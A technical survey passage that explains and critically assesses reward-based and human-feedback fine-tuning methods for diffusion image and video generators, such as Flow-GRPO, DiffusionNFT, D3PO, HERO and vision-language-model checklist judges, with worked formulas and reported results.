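AlignProp, introduced by Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), takes much the same approach as DRaFT. It treats the whole denoising chain as one network applied repeatedly to its own output. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the result as a single-step decision problem, in which the state is the prompt and the starting noise and the action is the finished image, whereas the same image would take 50 actions in DDPO.

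Plain backpropagation through this chain could need several terabytes of memory. According to *Text2Stereo* (2025), it also leads to mode collapse, in which the generator makes nearly the same image every time. AlignProp counters the collapse by cutting off the gradient at a randomly chosen step. *Text2Stereo* used AlignProp to train a generator to make pairs of images for the left and right eye, rewarding consistency between the two views and agreement with the prompt.

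### Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO

DDPO's calculation depends on the random noise that the sampler adds at each step. Flow-matching generators normally add none. They follow a fixed path from the starting noise to the image, so each step has only one possible action, and there are no likelihoods to compare and no alternatives to explore.

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both from 2025, put randomness back. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *UniGRPO*, give the formula for Flow-GRPO's sampling step. Let t run from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image, and let v be the network's predicted direction from image to noise. With a step of size Δ, the formula amounts to

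next x = x − Δ · [ v + (σ²/2t) · n ] + σ · √Δ · z, where n = x + (1 − t) · v

The quantity n is the network's estimate of the noise in the current picture, z is fresh random noise, and σ sets how much fresh noise to add. Each step removes a little more of the old noise than the usual solver would and puts new noise in its place. If σ is zero, the formula reduces to the usual solver. Otherwise the next x is drawn from a Gaussian, and the program can calculate likelihoods and importance ratios as DDPO does. DanceGRPO uses the same idea but adds the noise differently.

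The other new part comes from language models, where group relative policy optimization (GRPO) had become a popular training method. The generator makes several images for one prompt. Each image's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update uses this advantage instead of the raw reward. If four lighthouse images score 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. This is close to DDPO's running average for each prompt, but uses only the current group.

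Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify differences that don't matter. If the four scores are 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the last lighthouse gets an advantage of 1.73, more than the clear winner got in the first group. So if a reward model gives slightly different scores to images nobody can tell apart, those scores will push the generator about as hard as scores that reflect a real improvement.

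#### Adjustments to Flow-GRPO

Training on every step takes a lot of compute, so a faster version of Flow-GRPO adds noise and computes gradients only within a window of consecutive steps. Liu, Ye and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, used this version with further changes, including adopting a correction that centres importance ratios before clipping. Without the correction, these ratios tend to fall below 1 in diffusion models, by different amounts at different steps, so the upper clipping limit often fails to stop overconfident updates.

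They also replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared difference between the two generators' predicted directions. For this kind of sampler, the KL divergence at each step is proportional to that squared difference divided by the variance of the added noise. The usual penalty is therefore weak at steps with a lot of added noise, and training can exploit them. The new penalty applies equally at every step. In their tests, the usual penalty led to grid-like artefacts by update 250, while the new one kept training stable and the textures realistic.

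Another change concerns classifier-free guidance, in which a generator runs its network with and without the prompt at every step and exaggerates the difference. In 2023, Black and colleagues found that images deteriorated after the first round if they used guidance to make the images but not in the training calculation. Liu, Ye and colleagues left it out of both, which halves the number of network evaluations. When they turned guidance on for testing, the generator did at least as well as one trained with it.

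One comparison of methods used Bagel, a model that produces both text and images, after fine-tuning it on curated data. All the reinforcement learning runs used the same differentiable reward model, because ReFL requires one. Without any written reasoning before the image, the fine-tuned model scored 0.749 on ByteDance's own test of agreement with the prompt. ReFL raised this to 0.779 and Flow-GRPO to 0.811. Clark and colleagues had found in 2023 that training with the reward's gradient was efficient, but ReFL, which uses that gradient, still scored lower than Flow-GRPO here. A vision-language model scored the images on just 150 prompts, so people might not see the same difference.

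### DiffusionNFT

DiffusionNFT, also from 2025, needs only the finished images and their rewards, not the likelihoods of denoising steps. As in pretraining, it adds noise to an image and has the network predict the direction between image and noise. It then pulls the prediction towards the correct direction for good images and pushes it away for bad ones, whereas ordinary training would pull it towards the correct direction for every image.

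Ban and colleagues, who trained FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4 with this method, set out the calculation. Let v_old be the prediction of the generator that made the images and v the prediction of the generator in training. DiffusionNFT combines them into a positive and a negative prediction:

v⁺ = (1 − β) · v_old + β · v

v⁻ = (1 + β) · v_old − β · v

The positive prediction moves in the same direction as v, and the negative one moves the opposite way. (This β is a mixing constant, unrelated to the β in DPOK or RWR.) The loss compares both with the target, which is the correct direction for the image in question:

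loss = w · ‖v⁺ − target‖² + (1 − w) · ‖v⁻ − target‖²

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for images that did better than others in their group.

Suppose β is 1, the old prediction is 0 and the target is 1, so v⁺ equals v and v⁻ equals −v. For an excellent image, with w = 1, only the first term counts, and the loss is smallest when v is 1. For a terrible image, with w = 0, only the second term counts, and the loss is smallest when −v is 1, so v moves to −1, directly away from the target. In general, the loss is smallest when v is 2w − 1. An image with a weight of 0.8 therefore moves the prediction to 0.6, and an average image, with a weight of 0.5, leaves it at 0.

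Like the earlier reward-weighted regression, DiffusionNFT trains the generator on its own images with a version of the pretraining loss. It adds a negative term, which lets the generator learn from images that score poorly as well as those that score well.

### Methods in use for images and video in 2026

Group-relative training, which compares each image's score with its group's average, is well established for images. Ban and colleagues used DiffusionNFT, Liu, Ye and colleagues used Flow-GRPO, and the Qwen-Image-2.0 project also used a group-relative method. ReFL is still used, at least as a baseline.

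For video, Wang and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo-1.5 with GRPO in October 2026, using the samplers from Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO and a newer method, SAGE-GRPO. Backpropagating a reward is harder for video because the reward model, the decoder and many denoising steps of a whole clip have to fit in memory. Some researchers still do it, and Wang and colleagues cite Diffusion-DRF, a 2026 method that passes a vision-language model's feedback back through the generator.

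Even without this burden, their own runs used 64 A100 processors, with four clips per prompt. To save computation, they trained on shorter, lower-resolution clips than they used for testing. Ordinary GRPO improved results only a little. With the SAGE sampler and VideoScore2 as the reward, the total score on VBench-2.0, an automatic test, rose from 54.1 to 54.7.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to giving a whole clip one advantage, when the fault may be in a few frames. They used the gradient of the reward to find which parts of the clip affected the score most, and gave those parts more weight in the GRPO update. They did not pass this gradient back into the generator. With a general vision-language model as the reward, this raised the total to 57.7, compared with 54.5 for ordinary GRPO. These research runs do not show how companies train commercial video generators.

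### What a person could supply during an update

None of the updates in these experiments waited for a person. For most of the methods that was the researchers' choice, since the calculation would work equally well with a human score:

| Method | What an update needs from the reward | Whether a person could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| RWR | A score for each image, or a choice of which to keep | Yes, but Black and colleagues used 10,000 images per round |
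| DDPO, DPOK | A score for each image | Yes; 256 scores per round in DDPO's experiments |
| ReFL, DRaFT, AlignProp | A score and its gradient with respect to the image | No; only through a network trained on human labels |
| Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | A score for each image in a group | Yes; a ranking would do if the program converted it to numbers |
| DiffusionNFT | A weight between 0 and 1 for each image | Yes; even a yes or no would do |

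DDPO uses the reward only as a number that multiplies the gradient of the log-likelihood, so the same code works however that number is produced. If it is the size of a JPEG file, no human judgement enters the score. If it comes from LAION's aesthetic predictor, the score reflects 176,000 ratings that people gave beforehand, but the raters are outside the update loop. If the program stops after each batch and waits for someone to type in the scores, that person is in the loop. HERO, in which people judge samples during training, also uses DDPO for its updates.

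Training would take much longer if a person scored every image. Black and colleagues' DDPO runs processed 50,000 images in about four hours. At five seconds per image, a person would need 21 minutes to score each batch of 256 and about 69 hours for the whole run.

A person cannot take the reward model's place in ReFL, DRaFT or AlignProp, because she can say which of two images she prefers but not how much her rating of an image would change with a slight change in each of its several hundred thousand pixels. She can still be on the loop, by stopping the run or scaling down the result.

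## Training in which a person judges every batch

D3PO and HERO pause a generator's training while a person chooses the better of two images or marks the flawed ones. D3PO adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains language models on stored preference pairs without first fitting a reward model.

### The DPO loss and Diffusion-DPO

Developers usually use votes to improve a generator in two stages. They fit a reward model to the votes, then train the generator to maximise the model's reward minus a KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) merged these stages into one.

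They started from the solution to the second stage. If the penalty has strength β, the best possible generator is

p*(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) · exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z(c)

Here p_ref is the reference, usually the generator before training, and Z(c) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt c add up to one. Computing Z(c) would mean adding up every possible output. But the formula can be rearranged to give the reward:

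r(x, c) = β · ln[ p*(x | c) / p_ref(x | c) ] + β · ln Z(c)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(c) cancels. A developer can therefore fit the generator to the votes directly. Let R be an output's likelihood under the generator in training divided by its likelihood under the reference, with R_w for the output that the person preferred and R_l for the one she rejected. Then

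loss = −ln logistic( β · ln R_w − β · ln R_l )

This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with β · ln R in place of the score.

Before training, both ratios are 1, so the predicted chance of the person's choice is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training makes the preferred output 1.5 times as likely as before and the rejected output half as likely, the predicted chance rises to 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5), or 75%, and the loss falls to 0.29. If β were 0.1, the same change would raise the predicted chance to only 53%, and R_w would have to be about 59,000 times R_l for it to reach 75%. A small β therefore lets the generator move a long way from the reference.

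As in fitting a reward model, a pair changes the weights more when the model gave the person's choice a lower probability. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate when trained without this weighting. The loss depends only on the ratio of R_w to R_l, so values of 0.6 and 0.2 give the same 75%, even though the preferred output has become less likely than it was before training.

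Wallace, Dang and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO in 2023. It uses the pretraining loss in place of the exact likelihood of a diffusion model's image, which a program cannot compute. The program adds noise to both pictures in a pair and measures how well the generator removes it, compared with a reference model. The Diffusion-DPO loss falls if the generator improves on the reference more for the preferred picture than for the rejected one.

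Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues (2024) say in *HERO* that Diffusion-DPO used 851,000 preference pairs from Pick-a-Pic. They argue that collecting that many is too expensive for many narrower tasks, including matching one person's taste. Developers have nevertheless applied DPO widely to video generators, according to *FantasyHSI* (2025), which uses it to make clips obey physical laws.

In Diffusion-DPO, as with a frozen reward model, the voters are outside the update loop. But unlike a DDPO run with PickScore, Diffusion-DPO never scores the generator's new pictures. If training began to put two beacons on every lighthouse, the stored votes would probably include no judgments of that error.

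### D3PO

*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes D3PO, a method in which people judge new pictures in every round. The generator draws several pictures for one prompt from the same starting noise, and fresh noise at each later step makes them differ. People judge the finished pictures, the program updates the generator, and the next round uses the new weights.

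Applying DPO to the whole denoising process at once would have taken too much memory. Each step needs about 6 GB, even when training changes only small LoRA matrices, so 20 steps would need more than 100 GB. D3PO therefore treats each denoising step as an action, as DDPO does, and applies the DPO loss to one step at a time:

loss at step t = −ln logistic( β · ln R_w,t − β · ln R_l,t )

The ratio R_w,t compares how likely the generator in training and the reference are to take the step that led towards the preferred picture, and R_l,t does the same for the rejected one. As in DDPO, the program can compute both ratios exactly.

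People can't judge half-finished pictures, which look like noise. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that if a person prefers one finished picture to another, every step towards it was better than the corresponding step towards the other. A program learning a board game might similarly credit every move the winner made. With 20 steps, one human choice provides 20 training examples, though some must be wrong.

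Yang and colleagues argue that D3PO is equivalent to fitting an optimal reward model and then training against it, but their derivation leaves out the constant Z. The omission doesn't matter at the first step, where Z cancels because both pictures start from the same noise. At later steps the noisy arrays differ and Z may not cancel, so the equivalence is only approximate.

#### Tasks and labels

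Yang and colleagues first tested D3PO with a program in place of human judges. Depending on the task, the program chose the picture with the smaller file, the larger file or the higher LAION aesthetic score. D3PO received only these choices, while DDPO, DPOK and a reward-weighted method received the file sizes or aesthetic scores themselves. D3PO's results were nearly as good, so a training method can learn a lot from choices alone.

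They then turned to qualities for which they had no reliable automatic measure:

| Task | What people did | Judgements per round | Rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, from the prompt "1 hand" | Marked the deformed ones | 1,000 images | 5 | 5,000 |
| Safety, from suggestive prompts | Marked the unsafe ones | 1,000 images | 10 | 10,000 |
| Agreement with the prompt | Chose the better of two | 4,000 pairs | 10 | 40,000 |

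In the hand and safety tasks, the generator drew seven pictures at a time, and the program treated every unmarked picture as better than every marked one. An evaluator who marked four of the seven as deformed therefore produced 12 preference pairs, but one who marked all seven produced none. Hiranaka and colleagues later found that the untrained generator drew a normal hand 11.9% of the time. At that rate, about 41% of groups would contain no normal hand if the pictures were independent. The actual share was probably higher because the pictures in each group shared their starting noise.

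In these experiments, the generator from the end of each round became the reference for the next. The penalty therefore limited how far the generator could move in one round, but not its total drift over ten rounds. The people looking at the pictures had to decide whether it had drifted too far.

The share of normal hands rose over the five rounds. In a similar experiment with Anything v5, which generates anime characters, the share of deformed bodies fell sharply and then levelled off. In the safety experiment, one person labelled the pictures and another checked the labels. By the end, the generator consistently produced safe images from the suggestive prompts.

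The test of agreement with the prompt is the best evidence that other people would notice the improvement. Sixteen evaluators supplied the training judgements, and five others compared the results on 300 new sets of pictures. They chose D3PO's picture 55.7% of the time, compared with 18.7% for the reward-weighted method, 14.7% for the original generator and 11% for a generator fine-tuned on the preferred pictures. The test did not include DDPO with a reward model such as ImageReward. That comparison would have shown more directly whether the 40,000 new judgements were worth collecting.

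### HERO, step by step

Hiranaka and colleagues, most of them at Sony AI, designed HERO to learn from fewer judgements. One round works as follows:

1. The generator draws a batch of 64 or 128 pictures, and the program saves the starting noise for each.
2. A person marks the good pictures and chooses the best of them. The program counts the rest as bad.
3. The program trains a small network, the embedding, which turns each picture into a list of 4,096 numbers. Training moves the good pictures' lists closer to the best picture's list and moves the bad pictures' lists away from it.
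4. Each picture's reward is the similarity between its list and the best picture's list.
5. DDPO updates the generator with these rewards.
6. The next batch starts from noise close to the noise behind the good and best pictures.

Step 3 uses a triplet loss, so called because it compares three pictures at a time. Let S be the cosine similarity between two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The loss is

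max( 0, S(best, bad) − S(best, good) + 0.5 )

If a good picture has a similarity of 0.7 to the best one and a bad picture has 0.4, the loss is 0.2. It reaches zero when the gap between them is at least 0.5. (The published formula has the two similarities the other way round, which would push good pictures away from the best one.)

This turns a yes-or-no label into a finer score. A good picture that closely resembles the best one might get a reward of 0.9, and one that barely passed might get 0.5. But a good picture can get a low reward merely because it looks different from the one the evaluator chose.

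HERO uses an embedding network that turns pictures into scores based on human judgement. This is much like a reward model, though Hiranaka and colleagues say that HERO avoids training one. The network scores only pictures that the evaluator has just labelled, whereas PickScore has to extrapolate to pictures that no voter saw. HERO needs new labels to reward each batch, so the evaluator is in the loop of every update. She also has some of an overseer's power, because training can end when she is satisfied.

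In step 6, the program starts half of the new batch near the best picture's noise and the rest near the noise of the good ones. It adds only a little fresh noise, so the old and new starting points have a correlation of about 0.95. The new pictures therefore tend to resemble the chosen ones even before the generator has learned much. When Hiranaka and colleagues started every picture near the best one's noise, training became less stable, and the success rate on one task averaged 70.8%, compared with 75% for the half-and-half mixture.

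Much of HERO's improvement may come from the saved noise. HERO trains the generator on only the last few denoising steps, which cut the training time per round on the hand task from 595 seconds to 150. Like DRaFT's training on the last step, this is poorly suited to correcting the number of roses or adding a missing vase. Starting from noise that has already produced one rose in a vase would help with both.

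The generator still uses the saved noise after training, including in the tests, so the reported success rates reflect both the new weights and the selected noise. Hiranaka and colleagues do not report results for the original generator with the same noise, which would have been a useful control.

### HERO's results on hands

On the hand task, a picture counted as normal if it showed exactly five fingers, only one of them a thumb, in a physically possible pose. The original generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, produced a normal picture 11.9% of the time. After nine rounds of 128 pictures, or 1,152 judgements, HERO reached 34.2%. Hiranaka and colleagues compare this with 33.3% for D3PO after about 5,000 judgements, and conclude that HERO uses human feedback four times as efficiently.

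HERO's improvement over the original generator, averaged over eight runs, is large. The comparison with D3PO is less certain. Hiranaka and colleagues did not run D3PO themselves because it needed so many labels. They took its result from the D3PO paper, which shows a curve but gives no percentage in the text. Different people judged the hands in the two projects and may have had different standards for what counts as normal. HERO also benefited from selected starting noise. Each figure is based on about 1,000 pictures, so the 0.9-point gap could easily be due to chance. The results show at most that HERO did about as well as D3PO with fewer labels.

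The count of 1,152 excludes the extra effort of choosing the best picture. Hiranaka and colleagues timed their evaluators at about half a second per good-or-bad label and ten seconds to choose the best of 128. At that speed, judging the whole run would take about 11 minutes, and D3PO's 5,000 labels would take 42 minutes. One person could do either in an afternoon, but roughly two thirds of the generated hands would still be malformed.

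### Four other tasks

The other tasks had a budget of 512 judgements each, in eight rounds of 64. Three evaluators each trained a separate generator for every task. Hiranaka and colleagues compared HERO with three alternatives:

- **A rewritten prompt:** GPT-4 expanded the prompt, and the generator stayed the same.
- **DreamBooth:** this method fine-tunes a generator on a few example pictures. Here the evaluator chose the best four from the first batch.
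- **DDPO with PickScore:** the reward came from general preferences that people had expressed earlier, and training ran for 50 rounds instead of eight.

The figures are percentages of pictures that met the written conditions for the task:

| Prompt | Original | Rewritten prompt | DreamBooth | DDPO with PickScore | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35.4 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 71.0 | 80.7 |
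| A black cat sitting inside a cardboard box | 42.2 | 36.5 | 45.3 | 55.5 | 75.0 |
| A narcissus by a spring, with its reflection | 40.6 | 27.6 | 85.4 | 61.5 | 91.2 |
| Mountains seen from a train window | 41.2 | 93.8 | 92.2 | 37.5 | 99.5 |

The mountain task is an example of what a person can add to a general reward model. PickScore didn't help, and Hiranaka and colleagues suggest this is because most people prefer a landscape without a window in front of it. An evaluator who wants the window can mark the pictures that have one. But GPT-4's longer prompt, which described the window frame and the reflections in the glass, achieved nearly the same result without human labels or training.

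HERO's lead on the narcissus task is also less secure than it looks in the table. In a separate experiment, Hiranaka and colleagues tried eight combinations of prompts for DreamBooth, and five scored between 92% and 96%, above HERO's average. DreamBooth needed only four chosen pictures. HERO's advantage is clearest on the rose and cat tasks, which depend on number, colour and position. Even on these tasks, its results varied considerably between evaluators, with a standard deviation of 13 points for the cat.

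The evaluators who trained the generators also graded the results. Each graded every method for her own run, which kept the standard consistent. But an evaluator who has spent eight rounds rewarding a certain kind of cat may be more willing to accept that kind at the end. Written conditions reduce this problem more for objective matters, such as the number of roses, than for whether a cat's pose is feasible. D3PO's test is stronger in this respect because it used new evaluators.

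#### Are finer rewards better than yes or no?

Hiranaka and colleagues removed parts of HERO on the narcissus task and measured success on 200 pictures. The full method had a success rate of 91%. The rate was 78% when every good picture received a reward of 1 and every bad one 0. It was 82% when the reward was based on similarity to the average of the good pictures instead of to the best one, and 76% when that similarity was measured without the trained embedding.

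The gap between 78% and 91% is too large to be explained by the choice of 200 test pictures, but it comes from one task. The binary version's 78% is still nearly double the original generator's 40%. A developer who wants to keep the evaluator's job simple, or who worries about favouring pictures that resemble a single favourite, could reasonably start with the binary version.

### Whether the training carries over to other prompts

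Personal training would be much more useful if evaluators did not have to repeat it for every prompt. Hiranaka and colleagues tested whether it carries over to a new prompt, using generators that two evaluators had trained on the mountain task. One evaluator preferred green scenery and the other preferred snow. Given a prompt about a hiker looking at mountains from a hilltop, the first evaluator's generator produced green landscapes and the second's produced snowy ones.

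In a similar test of safety, an evaluator trained a generator to avoid nudity using the single prompt "sexy". When the researchers then tried it on 14 other suggestive prompts from the D3PO experiments, the share of safe pictures rose from 57.5% to 87.0%. That is a notable gain from a short run on a different prompt, since D3PO had used 10,000 labelled images for these prompts. About one picture in eight was still unsafe, too many for a public product to rely on this training alone.

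Both tests also reused the saved noise. If noise that produced a snowy mountain tends to produce pale, cold pictures from other prompts, part of the taste for snow could carry over even if the generator had learned nothing. The evidence that taste carried over is a set of sample pictures, with no count of how often it did.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is also an early generator with obvious faults. In the first batch of 128 hands, an evaluator could expect to find about 15 normal ones, which is enough for HERO to learn from. Like DDPO, HERO needs some successes to start. If a generator gets a difficult prompt right 1% of the time, a batch of 64 has about a 53% chance of containing no successes. With a modern generator, the problem may instead be that nearly every image looks good and the evaluator spends her time confirming it.

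### Steering the sampler without retraining the generator

If a generator already makes good pictures some of the time, a developer can use human labels to steer the denoising process and leave the generator's weights unchanged. Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, did this to suppress particular faults. A person labels some pictures as acceptable or not, and a small reward model learns r(x), the probability that picture x is acceptable. The aim is to draw pictures from a new distribution:

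p_censored(x) ∝ p(x) · r(x)

If the original generator is equally likely to draw two pictures, and the reward model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the first is nine times as likely as the second under the new distribution. To approximate this distribution, the program predicts the finished picture at each denoising step, calculates which small changes would raise ln r, and adjusts the denoising slightly in that direction.

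Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced prominent stray text in 23.7% of its pictures for the prompt "A photo of a human". About 600 labels, collected in no more than five minutes, reduced this to 1.24%. In a harder case, about 900 labels and 15 minutes reduced the share of bedroom pictures with visible faults from 12.6% to 1.36%.

Bad pictures were scarce in both experiments, so Yoon and colleagues trained five reward models, each on all the bad pictures and a different random selection of good ones. They multiplied the five models' scores, so a low score from any one model made the product low.

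Another experiment compares online and offline labels, which neither D3PO nor HERO did. A generator of tench, a kind of fish, drew a human face in 68.6% of its pictures, because its training photographs often showed anglers with their catch. In the offline version, people labelled 30 bad and 30 good pictures from the original generator. In the online version, they labelled 10 of each, used the resulting reward model to steer the generator, and labelled 10 more of each from the steered output, then repeated this once more. With the same number of labels, faces remained in 6.8% of pictures in the offline version and 2.2% in the online version. Refining the steering further reduced this to 1.0%.

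The second version probably worked better because its later labels covered the mistakes the system was still making. The benefit of online labels may be smaller when faults are rare. Yoon and colleagues did not repeat the labelling in those cases, because they estimated that a person might have to look through about 1,000 good pictures to find ten bad ones.

The few minutes in the title cover only the training labels, which Yoon and colleagues supplied themselves. They needed thousands more labels to measure the results, and they judged the loss of variety only by looking at samples. The method cannot improve pictures that are already acceptable. The labellers are in the loop only while the reward model is being built. After that, it steers each new picture without them.

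#### FABRIC

*FABRIC* (von Rütte, Fedele and colleagues, 2023) steers the generator with pictures the user has marked, without any training. A user sees a few pictures and marks one that she likes and one that she dislikes. While the generator draws the next batch, it also processes the marked pictures, with noise added to match the current step. Layers that normally relate different parts of one picture can then also draw on the marked pictures. In classifier-free guidance, the run with the prompt uses the liked pictures and the run without it uses the disliked ones, which moves the result towards what she liked and away from what she disliked.

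The user is in the loop of this refinement because FABRIC needs her choices to produce the next batch. Her choices do not change the generator's weights, so the next user starts with the same generator she did.

The published experiments replaced the user with automatic scoring. In one, the first version of the reward model HPS chose the best and worst of four pictures over three rounds, and PickScore measured the improvement. A second experiment chose pictures by their CLIP similarity to a target that an imaginary user had in mind. Scores rose in both, which shows that the mechanism responds to feedback but not that people found the pictures better. The pictures also quickly became almost identical, so a user would have had little to choose between. When von Rütte and colleagues randomly removed words from the prompt to restore some variety, the pictures got worse.

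### Human judgement in work from 2025 and 2026

In recent work, people more often judge the finished generator than the batches used to train it. *ExploreNet* (2026) trains image generators with automatic rewards, and graduate students volunteered to compare the results. In *Dynamic Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance via Online Feedback* (2025), the "online feedback" that adjusts each picture during sampling comes from small networks, including one trained to predict human preferences. People only compare the final images.

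Waiting for people may be a smaller obstacle than it was in 2023. *Correction Training for Diffusion Models* (2026) used Rapidata, a crowdsourcing service that can collect thousands of responses in a few minutes, to evaluate its images. If such a service took three minutes to judge each batch of 256 images, the 50,000 images in DDPO's early experiments would add about ten hours to a run, which is slow but practical for a research project. But a crowd would not replace HERO's single evaluator if the aim is to learn one person's taste.

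The prominent video projects collect human judgements before training, as Liu and colleagues did for VideoReward, though there may be others in which people judge every batch of clips. Another way to ease the burden of manual labelling, described in *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025), is to have AI models supply the judgements.

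## Vision-language models as judges in place of people

In the 2023 DDPO run whose prompts included a dolphin riding a bike, Black and colleagues used LLaVA in place of human raters. LLaVA briefly described what was happening in each picture, and the reward was the similarity between that description and the prompt.

The reward is the recall version of BERTScore, which compares the prompt with LLaVA's description of the image. A language model turns each word of both texts into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. Each word in the prompt is then matched to the closest word in the description, and recall is the average closeness. If the prompt is "a dolphin riding a bike" and the description is "a dolphin in the sea", "dolphin" has a good match but "riding" and "bike" do not, so the reward is low. "A dolphin on a bicycle" gets a higher reward because "bicycle" is close to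 "bike".

Recall measures matches only for the prompt's words, so a picture with three unrequested seagulls loses little or no reward. The reward also depends on which details LLaVA includes in its description, and a short description will rarely include a malformed fin. The researchers influenced the verdicts only by choosing the question, and Black and colleagues suggest that a language model could write the questions too.

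*TIT-Score* (2025), which evaluates images made from long prompts, also compares the prompt with text recovered from the image. It reports better agreement with human preferences on such prompts without any training. Other methods give the judge both the prompt and the image and ask for a verdict.

### Scores, comparisons and the probability of "yes"

The simplest way to use a judge is to ask it to score each image, but a judge that can choose from only a few numbers often gives two images the same score. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a 2025 benchmark that includes pairs of generated images with human verdicts. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, gave the higher score to the image people preferred in only 26.5% of pairs. Most of the other pairs were ties rather than wrong choices. Counting each tie as half a success gives 58.0%, which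 implies that about 63% of pairs were tied. When the scores differed, the judge was right about 72% of the time. Its main weakness was therefore its frequent ties, which are a problem for training methods that learn from score differences within a group of images.

A developer can instead show the judge both pictures and ask which is better. With this method, Qwen3-VL-8B matched people's choices on 59.4% of pairs. Comparisons take more computation, however. A group of 24 pictures needs 24 scores, but comparing every pair takes 276 verdicts.

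The order of the pictures can also affect the verdict. If a judge tends to choose whichever picture comes first, a generator whose pictures always come first will seem better than it is. Both Arena projects discussed below therefore evaluate each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. If position alone decides the verdict, each picture wins once and the bias cancels in the average. The pair then provides no information about quality, even if people would clearly prefer one picture. Publishing how often the two verdicts disagree would show how common such pairs are.

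A third method avoids most ties without comparing pictures. A language model assigns a probability to every word it could produce next. The program gives the model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the beacon is lit, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Two pictures of lighthouses that would both get a "yes" might score 0.93 and 0.71. A score of 0.71 does not mean that 71% of people would answer "yes".

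### A checklist for a red cat

Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, use a checklist of questions derived from the prompt. Before training, Gemini-3-Pro breaks each prompt into yes-or-no questions and notes which questions depend on others. One of their examples is "A red cat sitting on a blue chair", which produces the five questions below. Suppose one picture shows a red cat on a red chair, and another shows a red dog on a blue chair:

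| Question | Depends on | Red cat, red chair | Red dog, blue chair, dependencies ignored | Red dog, blue chair, dependencies used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a cat? | – | Yes | No | No |
| 2. Is the cat red? | 1 | Yes | Yes | Counts as no |
| 3. Is there a chair? | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Is the chair blue? | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Is the cat sitting on the chair? | 1 and 3 | Yes | Yes | Counts as no |
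| Score | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If the program ignores dependencies, the judge may wrongly credit the dog with the cat's colour and position, and the two pictures tie. With dependencies, a picture without the cat also fails every other question about the cat. When Ban, Xie and colleagues ignored dependencies in training, their generator won 45.8% of comparisons, judged by Gemini-3-Flash, against the one trained with the full method.

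All the questions count equally, so the penalty for leaving something out depends on how much the prompt says about it. If a prompt gives six details about a coat and mentions its wearer once, the coat's details would count for more than the wearer's face, even though no one chose that weighting.

The training prompts average about 18 questions each, and one has 70. An open model, Qwen3.5-27B, answers all the questions about a picture in one call. Checklists are also common in benchmarks. Ban, Xie and colleagues' own benchmark has 310 difficult prompts with about 30 questions each, and *Easier Painting Than Thinking* has 1,080 prompts and about 13,500 questions.

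To test whether it matters which model writes the questions, Ban, Xie and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a second set for the benchmark. The ranking of eleven image generators by average score hardly changed, and the two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.99. But when they compared the generators' pictures one prompt at a time, the correlation averaged only 0.67. Training depends on comparing pictures for the same prompt. Pictures from a single generator also tend to be more alike than pictures from eleven, so the choice of question writer could matter even more during training.

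#### Questions about what should not be there

These questions cover only what the prompt mentions, so a lighthouse with two beacons could get full marks. In their later training project for Arena, Ban and colleagues added a second checklist for unwanted additions, with about 26,000 questions for 10,000 prompts. But some prompts invite additions. "Cat in red moccasins" leaves the setting open, while a request for a pixel-art spaceship "with no background" does not. A Gemini model therefore classified each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and the second checklist affected the reward only for strict prompts.

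Two of the researchers checked this classifier by labelling 400 prompts themselves, without seeing its answers. Their labels matched the classifier's on 77.8% of prompts across the three classes, and on 89.5% when counting only whether a prompt was strict or not, which is the choice that controls the reward. A classifier that never chose "strict" would have matched on 69.5%, so 89.5% is good but less impressive than it sounds. The researchers disagreed with 20 of the classifier's 120 "strict" labels. In those cases, training would penalise additions that the researchers thought the prompt did not rule out.

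People did not check the questions about requested content in the same way. Ban and colleagues list this as a limitation and acknowledge that the questions may contain errors or ambiguities. If the prompt specifies a faint beacon but the checklist question is whether the beacon is bright, a judge that answers correctly will reward the wrong pictures, and testing its answers will not reveal the problem.

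### Learning the criteria from human choices

UnifiedReward, which Wang, Zang and colleagues introduced in 2025, relies heavily on human votes, unlike a checklist written from the prompt. According to Ban, Xie and colleagues, developers trained the second version, a vision-language model, on human comparisons and ratings covering image generation, image editing and video made from images, so that one model could score them all. It gives a single score for both beauty and agreement with the prompt. As with HPSv3, people supply the data but do not write the criteria.

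Kao and colleagues combine the two approaches by learning written rules from a small number of votes. AutoRubric-T2I works as follows:

1. The program selects 256 preference pairs from an existing dataset, favouring varied prompts and pairs with a clear winner.
2. Gemini-3-Flash receives each prompt, both pictures and the human choice. It explains the choice and turns the explanation into general rules.
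3. A VLM judge scores every picture against every rule, using the probability of "yes".
4. A regression finds the weights that best predict the human choices and discards the rules that contribute little.
5. The program finds pairs that the remaining rules put in the wrong order. Gemini proposes new rules to explain them, and the cycle repeats from step 3.

The regression in step 4 is the Bradley–Terry model with rules as its inputs. Let w_j be the weight of rule j, and d_j the preferred picture's score on that rule minus the rejected picture's. The program minimises

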